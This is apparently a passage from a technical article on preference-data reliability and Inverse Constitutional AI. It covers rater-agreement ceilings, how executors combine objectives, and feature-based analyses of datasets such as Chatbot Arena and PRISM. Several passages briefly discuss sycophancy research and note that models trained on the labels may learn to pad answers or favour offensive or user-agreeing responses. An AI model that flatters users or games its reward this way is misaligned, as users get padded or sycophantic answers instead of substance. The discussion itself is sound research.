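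A rule that always chose the longer response scored 62.2%, only 3.5 points below a human rater. When GPT-4o-mini voted by the objective "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", its votes matched 52.2% of AlpacaEval labels. The raters tended to choose longer responses, so the low figure probably comes from the objective's wording or from how the model applied it.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement in two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using individual labels that the datasets' creators had originally released only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each, who could mark a preference as slight or significant or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between two responses' scores gives the preference. Agreement was 0.268 for MultiPref and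 0.389 for HelpSteer2, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

They also found "diverging preferences" in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. A comparison counts as diverging if any two of its raters preferred different responses, unless every rater was indifferent or had only a slight preference. These percentages therefore don't measure how often two raters disagree either.

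Published agreement rates can overstate how much raters agreed in the raw labels. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the comparisons with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) attributes the high reliability of a larger successor dataset partly to the same kind of filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. An objective can score higher on filtered data, but that score applies only to comparisons on which people mostly agreed.

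### A simple ceiling

Suppose that in every comparison there is one response that raters generally prefer, and that each rater independently chooses it with probability $r$. Two raters agree if both choose it or if neither does, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two raters agree 66% of the time, $r$ is about 78%. An objective that always picked the generally preferred response would therefore match about 78% of single labels. An accuracy of 70% would be 20 points above chance, out of a possible 28.

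AlpacaEval's published rate of 65.7% measures how often one rater agrees with the majority of three others. That majority picks the preferred response with probability $R = r^3 + 3r^2(1-r)$, so the published rate equals $rR + (1-r)(1-R)$, which gives an $r$ of about 74%. Treating the published rate as agreement between two raters would put the ceiling four points too high.

Kappa is $2A-1$ in this model, which allows a conversion for the other two datasets. The conversion is approximate because their kappa is weighted and their raters could express ties.

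| Dataset | Published figure | Implied agreement between two raters | Implied ceiling for single labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 65.7%, one rater against the majority of three | 61% | 74% |
| MultiPref | weighted kappa of 0.268 | 63% | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | weighted kappa of 0.389 | 69% | 81% |

Combining labels raises the ceiling, because individual lapses partly cancel out. In this model, the majority of AlpacaEval's four raters, with ties broken at random, is exactly as reliable as a majority of three. With $r$ at 74%, a perfect objective would match 83% of these majority labels. GPT-4o's 68.5% with a constitution and 72.6% without one should therefore be compared with 83%, not with 100% or 74%.

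### When some comparisons are harder than others

The calculation assumes that $r$ is the same for every comparison, which can't be right. Almost everyone rejects a response that ignores the question, while a choice between two good poems may be close to a coin flip.

Suppose raters choose the preferred response 90% of the time in half the comparisons and 50% of the time in the rest. Two raters agree 82% of the time in the easy half and 50% in the hard half, so the overall rate is again 66%. But a perfect objective would match only 70% of single labels, the average of 90% and 50%, rather than 78%.

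For a given rate of agreement, the ceiling is lower when comparisons vary in difficulty. It is lowest when raters are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, in which case it equals the rate of agreement. If two raters agree 66% of the time, the true ceiling is therefore between 66% and 78%.

Any accuracy that a reward model reaches is a lower bound on the ceiling. The best reward model that Zhang and colleagues tested matched about 66% of individual raters' labels on 500 new MultiPref comparisons and 68% on 500 from HelpSteer2. The ceilings probably lie between these figures and the 76% and 81% in the table.

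Averaging the size of the majority over all comparisons overestimates the ceiling when there are few raters. If four raters all flipped coins, the larger side would contain 69% of the votes on average, even though no objective could beat 50%. Agreement between pairs of raters doesn't have this bias.

### Disagreement that isn't error

The model also treats every departure from the general preference as a lapse. Zhang and colleagues challenge this assumption. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories and assigned one or more of these to each of 50 diverging comparisons from each dataset.

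| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from people wanting different things. The percentages are imprecise, with only 50 comparisons per dataset, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. They agreed moderately on the categories, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The conclusion is still plausible, since one person could easily want 350 words about gold and silver necklaces and another want 50.

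If it is right, the ceiling applies only to an objective that ignores who the rater is. Suppose 80% of raters always choose the shorter response and 20% always choose the longer one. Two raters agree 68% of the time, the formula gives an $r$ of 80%, and "select the more concise response" matches 80% of labels. The remaining 20% aren't mistakes, so a researcher could match every label by using a separate objective for each group.

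Shared habits cause a different problem because they can raise the ceiling without improving the raters' judgement. If tired raters all drift towards the longer response, for example, they agree more often and the ceiling rises. The ceiling therefore measures how predictable the labels are.

A language model's votes don't show which comparisons human raters disagree on. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to judge the MultiPref responses, using a standard prompt that allowed ties. The model picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where raters' preferences diverged and in 73.1% of those where raters clearly agreed on the better response.

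One remedy is to keep the share of raters who chose each response instead of reducing their votes to a single choice. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this for training data from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and other datasets, counting a tie as half a vote for each side and discarding even splits. A test of objectives could use the same shares to report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided comparisons. An objective that is accurate only on the unanimous ones probably describes something nearly everyone wants.

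### Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo

Scores can also be calculated separately for each type of rater. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts labelled each comparison, and GPT-4-Turbo supplied a fifth label. Findeis and colleagues calculated strength for each set of labels, using the same comparisons and the same annotator's votes on the traits. The sets differed most on the following five traits.

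| Trait | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Non-experts, set 1 | Non-experts, set 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

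Each set contains labels from many people, so no column describes an individual. The two sets from the same type of rater never differ by more than 0.02, which is about the margin of error. The gap between experts and non-experts on verbosity is 0.05 to 0.07, too large to be sampling error. A rule that picks the more verbose response, and flips a coin when the trait doesn't apply, would match about 65% of the experts' labels and 68.5% of the non-experts'. Pooling all the human labels would give a strength of about 0.34, which is wrong for both groups.

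Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and GPT-4-Turbo even more so, may follow simpler rules that the traits capture well. But the experts could have the same preferences as the non-experts and apply them less consistently. Random lapses would shrink every strength by the same proportion, and the experts' strengths are indeed between 84% and 94% of the non-experts' on all five traits. If two experts agree with each other at least as often as two non-experts do, inconsistency can't explain the experts' lower strengths.

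Analysing raters individually would show more, but sampling error soon limits the results. If a rater labelled 100 comparisons, the accuracy measured for that rater has a margin of error of about ±9 points, even if the objective applies to every comparison. A researcher who tests the same objective on 200 raters also needs to correct for 200 tests.

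## Testing several objectives together

Most datasets need more than one objective, and the annotator's votes on them often conflict. A constitution lists the objectives but has no rule for resolving conflicts or for choosing when no objective applies. Clifford and colleagues use the term "executor" for whatever turns the list into a single choice, from a simple counting rule to a language model.

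### One comparison, three executors

In the basil example, the rater preferred the two-sentence answer (Response A) to the numbered list of eight tips (Response B). Suppose a constitution has four objectives, and researchers have already measured the accuracy of each on other comparisons.

| "Select the response that…" | Accuracy elsewhere | Vote on the basil comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| declines to answer | 80% | not applicable |
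| is more concise | 65% | A |
| has a numbered list | 60% | B |
| is more detailed | 58% | B |

Majority vote picks B by two to one. Priority vote uses the most accurate objective that applies, so it skips the objective about declining and picks A because A is more concise.

A language model given the whole list of objectives (the model judge) could pick either response. It might pick the single tip because a simple question needs only a short answer, or the eight tips because they are more useful than one. It might also reject the eight tips because the sixth contains a mistake, although no objective mentions mistakes. The judge replies with only one letter, so its reply wouldn't show which reason led to the choice.

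The better counting rule depends on how the objectives' errors are related. If the errors were independent, and the rater was equally likely to prefer either response before anyone looked at the votes, the probability that the rater preferred A would be

$$\frac{0.65\times0.40\times0.42}{0.65\times0.40\times0.42+0.35\times0.60\times0.58}\approx 0.47$$

This slightly favours B, as does a majority vote. But a list of eight tips is almost certain to be the more detailed response too, so the vote on detail may only repeat the vote on lists. Leaving out the vote on detail raises the probability to 55%, which favours A.

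When none of the objectives applies, there are no votes to count, and Clifford and colleagues' majority rule picks the response in position A, as it does for any tie. Because they also swapped the positions in their data, this choice should be right about half the time. The model judge still gives an answer in these cases, but it can't base that answer on the constitution.

### Discoverer, annotator and executor

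In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues split the process into three roles. The discoverer writes candidate objectives, the annotator votes on each comparison according to each objective, and the executor makes the final choice. The team ran the process with six language models on each of three datasets, for 18 combinations. Each model wrote its own objectives, voted according to them, and acted as the model judge for its own constitution. AlpacaEval supplied 520 training and 128 test comparisons, while Chatbot Arena and PRISM each supplied 800 training and 400 test comparisons.

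The original method built each constitution from a pool of 100 candidate objectives. A program chose 30 of them greedily, one at a time without revising earlier choices. At each step, it added the objective that gave the highest majority-vote accuracy on the training labels when combined with those already chosen. This seldom selects near-duplicates, because repeating a vote corrects few mistakes. Clifford and colleagues stopped at 30 because longer lists brought little improvement. On Chatbot Arena, longer lists did worse because weak objectives began to outvote better ones.

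The comparison covered five executors: the model judge, majority vote, priority vote, a decision tree and LightGBM. A decision tree is a flow chart that checks one vote at a time and reaches a choice at the end of each branch. LightGBM is a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

The model judge had an advantage over the other four. Its prompt includes the user's question, while the voting prompt has no separate place for it. The judge is also asked which response is "better overall", which encourages it to consider qualities that aren't on the list.

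### Results with the original objectives

The table gives average reconstruction accuracy over the 18 combinations. "Refined" objectives come from ICAI+, the repair procedure. The test figures have 95% margins of between 1.9 and 3.0 points.

| Executor | Original, training | Original, test | Refined, training | Refined, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge | 66.4% | 64.5% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
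| Majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2% | 60.1% | 67.6% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 68.8% | 61.3% | 70.4% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 63.2% | 58.0% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

With the original objectives, majority vote scored three points higher than the model judge on training data but almost four points lower on test data. The judge's lead on test data is probably real, because it scored higher in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other.

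Greedy selection explains much of the fall in majority vote's accuracy, because it also favored objectives that matched training labels by chance. When Clifford and colleagues instead selected objectives by correct votes minus incorrect ones, accuracy fell from 66.8% in training to 62.7% on test data, compared with a fall from 70.5% to 61.5% under greedy selection. The greedy lists were more varied and easier to read, but they didn't predict new labels any better.

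On test data, the judge and majority vote chose the same response in 73.4% of comparisons. In the other 26.6%, exactly one of them was right. The judge's overall accuracy was 3.8 points higher, so the judge alone was right in 15.2% of all comparisons and majority vote alone in 11.4%. The judge was therefore right in about 57% of their disagreements, which means it was applying a noticeably different rule that worked only a little better.

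### How ICAI+ refines objectives

Many of the original objectives applied to almost nothing, and some of the broad ones were vague. ICAI+ changes only the discovery stage and is meant to fix both problems before an objective reaches the constitution.

1. The program sets aside up to 100 training comparisons for checking candidates.
2. The discoverer sees labelled comparisons and writes rules of at most 20 words to explain the choices.
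3. The annotator applies each rule to the set-aside comparisons, while the program keeps track of relevance and accuracy.
4. The program drops a rule that doesn't reach the minimum relevance or accuracy.
5. If accuracy is between 55% and 65% (60% and 70% in one combination), the discoverer sees examples where the rule failed and others where it worked. It must rewrite the rule to correct the failures without losing the successes.
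6. The rewritten rule goes back into the pool, where the annotator tests it like any other candidate.
7. The process ends when 50 rules have passed.

Suppose an objective asks for concrete examples, and the annotator votes on 60 comparisons and matches 36 of the human labels. That is 60% accuracy, so the objective needs rewriting. If the user had asked for a short answer in many of the mismatched comparisons, the discoverer might add "unless the user asks for brevity".

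The rewritten rule is checked against the same set-aside comparisons that the discoverer used to repair it, so only the test data can show whether an exception also helps on other comparisons.

Clifford and colleagues tested whether rewriting objectives helps beyond filtering them. They drew equal numbers of rewritten and never-rewritten objectives from the ICAI+ results and used each set for a majority vote with ten objectives. Both sets had passed the same filters, but the rewritten objectives did significantly better.

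ICAI+ needs about 2,000 model calls for discovery in each run, compared with about 100 for the original method. To keep the total cost similar, Clifford and colleagues used a pool of 50 refined objectives instead of 100. Majority vote lost 5.6 points between training and test data with the refined objectives and 8.8 with the original ones. The smaller pool may account for part of that difference, because greedy selection has fewer opportunities to pick objectives that happen to fit the training data when it chooses 30 from 50 rather than from 100.

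### Why the combined score rose so little

Averaged over all 18 combinations, refinement raised the objectives' relevance on test data from 17% to 50% and their accuracy from 59.6% to 62.4%. The figures for individual models are less trustworthy. The paper's training and test tables list the models in different orders, but the refined figures appear in nearly the same sequence in both. Most of them are therefore probably on the wrong rows in one table, though this doesn't affect the overall averages.

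The model judge gained only one point from the better objectives, while majority vote gained four. The gains also varied by dataset, as these averages over the six models show.

| Dataset | Judge, original | Judge, refined | Majority, original | Majority, refined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval | 64.9% | 68.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 60.5% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| PRISM | 68.2% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% |

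All of the judge's average gain comes from AlpacaEval, where three points is about four of the 128 test comparisons. The judge's score rose in 12 of the 18 combinations, which could easily be chance, while majority vote improved in 16.

Overlap between objectives limits how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. With 30 objectives, an average relevance of 17% gives about five votes per comparison, and 50% gives about fifteen. If fifteen votes were each right 62% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 80% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 64.6% of the time, less than the roughly 68% expected from three such votes, so most of the extra votes must have repeated one another.

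The wording of the refined objectives suggests why. When Clifford and colleagues ranked them by correct minus incorrect votes on AlpacaEval, five of the top ten were some version of preferring concrete examples or specific details. Greedy selection makes the objectives more varied, but the annotator may still choose the same response under objectives that are worded quite differently. For example, a response that answers every part of the question is usually also the more detailed one.

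The judge had less to gain because it never uses the votes. An objective that applies to 1% of comparisons contributes almost nothing to a majority vote, but a judge can ignore it when it doesn't apply and choose by its own standards. If those standards already favour accurate and complete answers, adding an objective favouring them changes few choices. Clifford and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Without a default score for comparison, we don't know how much of the judge's 65.5% came from the objectives. Disagreement among raters also limits how well either executor can do.

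Clifford and colleagues conclude that relevance and accuracy poorly predict the combined score once objectives reach a basic standard. That fairly summarizes the results for the judge, but majority vote did benefit from better objectives, so the two measures have some value if the executor counts votes.

After refinement, the judge led majority vote by only 0.9 points, and all of this lead came from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. Averaged over the other five, the judge and majority vote, a counting rule that anyone can inspect, both scored about 66%. GPT-5.4-nano seems to be much better at choosing a response overall than at applying objectives one by one. On AlpacaEval, for example, it scored 66.4% as judge, while majority vote scored 57.0% with its votes.

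Agreement between the judge and majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, but they still disagreed on more than a fifth of comparisons. The judge was right in about 52% of those disagreements.

### Why small decision trees count votes badly

In these experiments, a decision tree did worse than majority vote, even on training data, although it can learn exceptions such as "follow concision unless the response refuses to answer". Clifford and colleagues attribute this to the way a tree has to count votes.

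With three objectives that always vote for A or B, the tree checks the first two votes and can stop if they agree. If they disagree, it checks the third. There are six ways to reach an answer, and each needs its own leaf, or end point. The tree can't keep a running total, so "A then B" and "B then A" need separate branches even though the count is the same.

Clifford and colleagues prove that, for an odd number $d$ of objectives, a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves to reproduce majority vote exactly, so its size grows exponentially with $d$. A leaf can return A only if its branch includes votes for A from more than half of the objectives, because the unchecked votes might all be for B. Each leaf therefore covers only a small fraction of the possible vote patterns, and the tree needs many leaves to cover them all.

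With 29 objectives, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 16,384 leaves, but counting the branches directly gives about 155 million. The training sets had at most 800 comparisons, so nearly all the leaves in a tree of that size would have no data.

A decision tree can easily represent priority vote. It checks the most accurate objective first, stops if that objective votes, and otherwise moves on to the next. With 30 objectives that can each vote A, B or "not applicable", this takes only 61 leaves. Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid overfitting, and a small tree will tend to learn something close to priority vote.

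The refined results fit this explanation well. The trees agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of test comparisons but with majority vote on only 83.7%, and their accuracy was almost identical to priority vote's. LightGBM, which can approximate counting by adding up many small trees, had the same accuracy as majority vote, 64.6%.

However, the proof covers only trees that reproduce majority vote exactly. When objectives overlap heavily, a small tree might come close to majority vote by checking a few representative votes. The trees scored 2.3 points below majority vote, so exact counting was useful here, but the gap was much smaller than the number of leaves might suggest.

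### Dividing the credit

Clifford and colleagues argue that reconstruction accuracy depends on both the constitution and the executor. The strongest evidence is that refinement raised accuracy by four points with majority vote but only one with the judge, so any assessment of the refined constitutions has to specify the executor.

Disagreement between executors is less conclusive evidence, because some of it has nothing to do with how they combine objectives. If majority vote had no votes, or a tie, in 20% of comparisons, it would agree with the judge on only about half of those, which alone would produce about 10 of the original 26.6 points of disagreement. Such cases show that the constitution is incomplete rather than that the two executors resolve conflicts differently. Moving from about five votes per comparison to fifteen should leave fewer comparisons without any votes, which may explain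 part of the rise in agreement after refinement. Clifford and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

Chance variation also adds to the disagreement. One model changed about a fifth of its votes when it applied the same objectives again, so the judge may change some of its choices between runs too. Running the judge twice on every comparison would measure this, and the rate at which its two choices match would be a better standard than 100% agreement.

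The executors also differ in how much of their accuracy can be credited to the objectives. Majority vote only counts the annotator's votes on each objective, so any accuracy above chance comes from the objectives as the annotator applied them. The annotator's own preferences may have affected those votes, but a researcher can trace each choice back to the votes. A model judge could achieve much of its accuracy without the objectives.

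Each model judged only with its own constitution, so a poor result could come from either the constitution or the model applying it. A better design would give every constitution to every model, and also run each model with no constitution. For six models and all 928 test comparisons, this would take about 39,000 calls. The paper's experiments used about 350,000 calls and cost an estimated $250, so this test would cost roughly $30 at the same average price.

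The comparisons where executors disagree may be more useful than the average score to anyone about to train a chatbot on preference data. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging these comparisons for human review, because the constitution may be vague there or may fail to settle a conflict. In the basil comparison, a reviewer might add to the constitution that short answers are better for simple questions.

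### Objectives from debates between personas

A model asked only once why a rater chose a response tends to give one kind of reason. This is a particular problem in creative writing, where a reader may weigh plot, style and originality at once. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model adopt several personas (characters or points of view) that debate each comparison. The debate produces competing reasons for the choice, from which the method derives a list of objectives. Two kinds of executor, a language model and a decision tree, then use the list.

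Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of creative preferences, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench. Averaged across tasks, it predicted preferences better than earlier objective-based methods and prompts that asked a model to deliberate. The comparison with deliberation helps rule out extra reasoning as the only cause of the improvement. The method could still have done worse on some tasks, since these results are averages.

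Language-model annotators also preferred the resulting constitutions. This is much weaker evidence, since a model can favor a well-written list that has little to do with the raters' choices. The personas are also simulated, so a debate can include reasons that no rater had. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses reasons from people, and survey participants strongly preferred its constitution. But a model trained on that constitution and a model trained on one from Inverse Constitutional AI performed about equally well on benchmarks.

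A debate can supply objectives that a single prompt would miss, but the executor still has to settle conflicts between them, and a longer list may produce more conflicts. If Kingslin and colleagues' decision trees are small, a few objectives will tend to decide each comparison. This suits a reader with one overriding concern better than a reader who weighs many small concerns.

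## What a high score shows, and how rival explanations are tested

An objective that has passed the earlier checks matches more labels on new comparisons than chance or the annotator's own preferences would. Someone can therefore use it to predict raters' choices in similar comparisons, and a model trained on the labels may learn to follow it. But the raters may have chosen for another reason, because an objective can score well just by favouring the same responses as the one they actually used.

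### Objectives that nobody intended

Findeis and colleagues claim only correlation. They reply in *Feedback Forensics* that even an unintended objective can have consequences when developers use the data to train or evaluate models.

This matters most when the objective is harmful. When two responses in the Arena data differed in offensiveness, voters usually chose the more offensive one. The labels don't record why, so a reward model trained on them may learn to give offensive answers higher scores. Findeis and colleagues also mention OpenAI models that kept bringing up goblins because of flawed personality training.

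The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that competed on Chatbot Arena was more verbose than the public release in nearly every comparison (strength 0.97) and used more bold and italics (0.96). This pattern is suggestive because Arena voters prefer long, formatted answers. But the comparison covers only what the two models wrote, so it can't show how Meta produced the difference.

Developers have a reason to separate correlated objectives even if they don't care why raters preferred one answer to another. If raters picked answers that were both longer and more detailed, a chatbot trained on their labels could learn to add detail or just to add words, since both fit the labels equally well. The difference appears only when the chatbot writes its own answers, because it can pad an answer without adding detail.

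### Traits that occur together

A longer answer has more room for headings, examples and correct facts, so an objective about any one of these will match some human preferences because of the others. In an appendix to *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues measured how closely the traits go together in Arena data. For each pair of traits, they calculated Cohen's kappa between the annotator's votes on the comparisons where it had voted on both. They also calculated the overlap, the number of comparisons where both traits applied divided by the number where at least one did. A high kappa with little overlap means the votes on the two traits agree, but only in a small part of the data.

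Some results were easy to predict, such as concision opposing verbosity and an avoidant tone going with refusals. But votes for factual correctness also tended to agree with votes for each of the other four traits that Arena voters most encouraged, so it is unclear whether the five are separate preferences or several descriptions of one preference.

The strengths reported earlier rule out some explanations. If voters followed one trait alone and flipped a coin when it didn't apply, no other trait could have a higher strength, because it would predict votes better than chance only where it agreed with the first. Correctness has a strength of 0.11 and verbosity 0.16, so a preference for correct answers can't fully explain the preference for long ones, though a preference for long answers could explain the preference for correct ones. But this argument relies on the annotator's votes, and its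 votes on correctness were among its least reliable.

### Length and detail in a worked example

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the annotator judges one response in each comparison to be more detailed. That response is longer than the other in 700 comparisons, shorter in 100, and the same length in 200.

The table shows how many labels match "select the more detailed response" under two assumptions. In the first, raters care only about length. They choose the longer response 75% of the time and choose at random when the lengths are equal. In the second, they care only about detail and choose the more detailed response 65% of the time.

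| The more detailed response is | Comparisons | Matches if only length matters | Matches if only detail matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| longer | 700 | 525 (75%) | 455 (65%) |
| shorter | 100 | 25 (25%) | 65 (65%) |
| equally long | 200 | 100 (50%) | 130 (65%) |
| All comparisons | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 650 (65%) |

The objective scores 65% whether raters care about detail or only about length. The two cases can be distinguished by matching responses for length: on the 200 pairs of equal length, accuracy falls to 50% if raters care only about length and stays at 65% if they care about detail. The margin of error on 200 votes is about ±7 points, which is small enough to tell these results apart.

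Matching responses by length can also lead researchers to reject a true explanation. Adding detail takes more words, so two responses of the same length will usually differ less in detail than two of different lengths. Raters who want detail may not notice these smaller differences, and accuracy on the matched pairs will then drop towards 50% as well.

The 100 comparisons where the more detailed response is shorter provide a better test. If raters had even a slight preference for detail and didn't care about length, accuracy on these comparisons would be above 50%. An accuracy of 25% means something other than detail is leading raters to choose the longer response.

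Only 300 of the 1,000 comparisons are useful for either check, and a real dataset may have fewer. Researchers who can pay for new labels could choose comparisons in which the rival objectives favour different responses, since every label then supports one objective over the other.

### Different constitutions with the same score

Whole constitutions can also be rival explanations, because very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a name Leo Breiman took in 2001 from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

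Clifford and colleagues give an example of this from PRISM, although they don't use that term. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a constitution with the original method, then used it to choose between responses in new comparisons. DeepSeek's choices matched 65.7% of the labels and GPT-4o-mini's matched 66.0%. Yet the first ten objectives in the two constitutions have none in common. DeepSeek's include focusing on relationships, showing that the response understands the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to say more, giving practical cash-flow advice and describing cleaning steps in more detail.

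Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores matched, so the example shows that such pairs exist but not that they are common. It is also doubtful that either constitution explains the labels. Half of DeepSeek's 30 objectives applied to no more than about 2% of the training comparisons, and half of GPT-4o-mini's to no more than about 7%. An objective about cleaning, for example, applies to few PRISM conversations. In most comparisons, the models' choices probably reflected their own default preferences instead of the listed objectives, so the models might have scored about the same with almost any list.

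Majority vote avoids this problem because it only counts votes on the objectives. Clifford and colleagues found that, with refined objectives, majority vote matched an average of 65.8% of new labels using the varied lists from greedy selection, and 65.9% using the more repetitive lists chosen by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The lists could differ only so much, since any two sets of 30 drawn from the same 50 objectives share at least ten.

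Two constitutions with the same score can make different choices. If each matches 66% of labels, they could agree with each other on every comparison, or on as few as 32% if they never got the same label wrong. Their rate of agreement is therefore worth measuring. If they nearly always agree, they are close to being the same rule in different words, at least for this dataset. If they often disagree, new labels on the comparisons where they differ could show which one predicts better.

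### Regression on several features

Matching works for one or two traits, but the researcher soon runs out of pairs that are alike in length, format, tone and everything else. Logistic regression estimates the separate effects from all the comparisons at once:

$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if Response A has more of feature $j$, −1 if Response B does, and 0 if neither does. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference between two scores replaced by a weighted sum of features. The weight $\beta_j$ measures how much feature $j$ changes the prediction when the other features stay the same.

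In the worked example, if raters cared only about length, a regression on length and detail would give length a weight of about 1.1 and detail a weight of zero. If they cared only about detail, length would have a weight of about 0 and detail a weight of about 0.62. The regression distinguishes the two cases even though the simple score for detail is 65% in both.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had a language model mark how the responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then used a regression on all the features together to predict the human choices. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors.

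Regression needs more data when features are strongly correlated. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight is roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Length and detail have a correlation of about 0.67 in the example, so the factor is about 1.8. At a correlation of 0.95 it is about 10, so a researcher would need about ten times as many comparisons to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated features.

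Some features are also harder to measure than others, and more data doesn't solve this problem. A program can count words perfectly, but an annotator often misjudges which response is more accurate. If raters choose accurate answers and these tend to be longer, the regression will give length some of the weight that belongs to accuracy, because length carries information about accuracy that the annotator's votes missed. Unmeasured features cause a worse version of the same problem. The regression can't hold them constant, so it attributes their influence to whichever measured features occur with them.

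### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A list of features written in advance is likely to leave something out. *What's In My Human Feedback?* therefore finds the features in the responses before using the labels. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model to turn both responses in each comparison into vectors, then subtracted one from the other to represent how they differed. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in each comparison. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.

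The features start as numbers without names. GPT-5 proposed a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five comparisons in which the feature was strongly active. GPT-5-mini then used that description to vote on 300 other comparisons, as an annotator uses an objective. The researchers kept the feature only if the votes correlated significantly with the feature's values.

They applied the method to seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. For each feature, they estimated how much it changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

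| Dataset | The response… | Change in win rate | Share of comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| PRISM | won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 points | 10% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

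These changes are on the same scale as kappa. A change of −31 points means that, at equal length, the response that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time and the other response wins about 65.5%.

Together, the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a comparison that Response A won than to one that Response A lost, so guessing gives 0.5. A few readable features therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining gap shows that the responses contain information that helps predict choices and that the features miss.

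The estimated effects of individual features control only for length, so the +19 points for formatting on Arena could include some of the effect of any other trait that often accompanies formatting. The researchers did test at least one rival explanation. Arena voters disliked responses that avoided sexual descriptions (−14 points), which might only have reflected a dislike of refusals. The effect persisted when the regression included the refusal feature, and it didn't change when the researchers removed every comparison with an explicit refusal. This is good evidence against that explanation, but others remain untested.

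The features probably miss some factual errors, such as a mistake in one of several tips about basil. The researchers removed mathematics and coding questions partly because embeddings probably don't record whether an answer is right, but answers to other questions can be wrong too. If formatted answers contain fewer mistakes, the analysis will attribute some of people's preference for correct answers to formatting.

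#### Sustainability in Community Alignment

The sustainability result shows how an accurate correlation can mislead. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four candidate responses to each prompt and was told to make them reflect diverse values. Responses that emphasised sustainability did very badly, but raters seem to have rejected them as irrelevant digressions. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts had little to do with sustainability. Someone who read only the table might conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment, even though three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

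The objective "select the response that doesn't emphasise sustainability" would pass the test on this dataset, and probably on fresh comparisons from the same source. It would fail on questions about recycling, where the same raters might well want the subject discussed. A reward model could make the same mistake if it learned to penalise the topic everywhere. Testing the objective separately on prompts where the topic is relevant would show whether raters dislike the subject or dislike digressions.

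Comparing datasets can provide similar evidence, because traits that occur together in one may not in another. The researchers had GPT-5-mini vote on a shared set of features in up to 10,000 comparisons per dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in Anthropic's data. Arena voters favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. A preference that reverses between datasets depends on the people, the prompts or the other responses available. Raters consistently favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting across datasets, so those results are less likely to depend on one dataset's mix of traits.

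#### Comparing features with raters' explanations

Some Community Alignment raters explained why they preferred a response, which allows a more direct check. The researchers took 5,000 comparisons and asked a language model whether the rater's explanation matched any of the features active in that comparison. The model found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four inactive features chosen at random.

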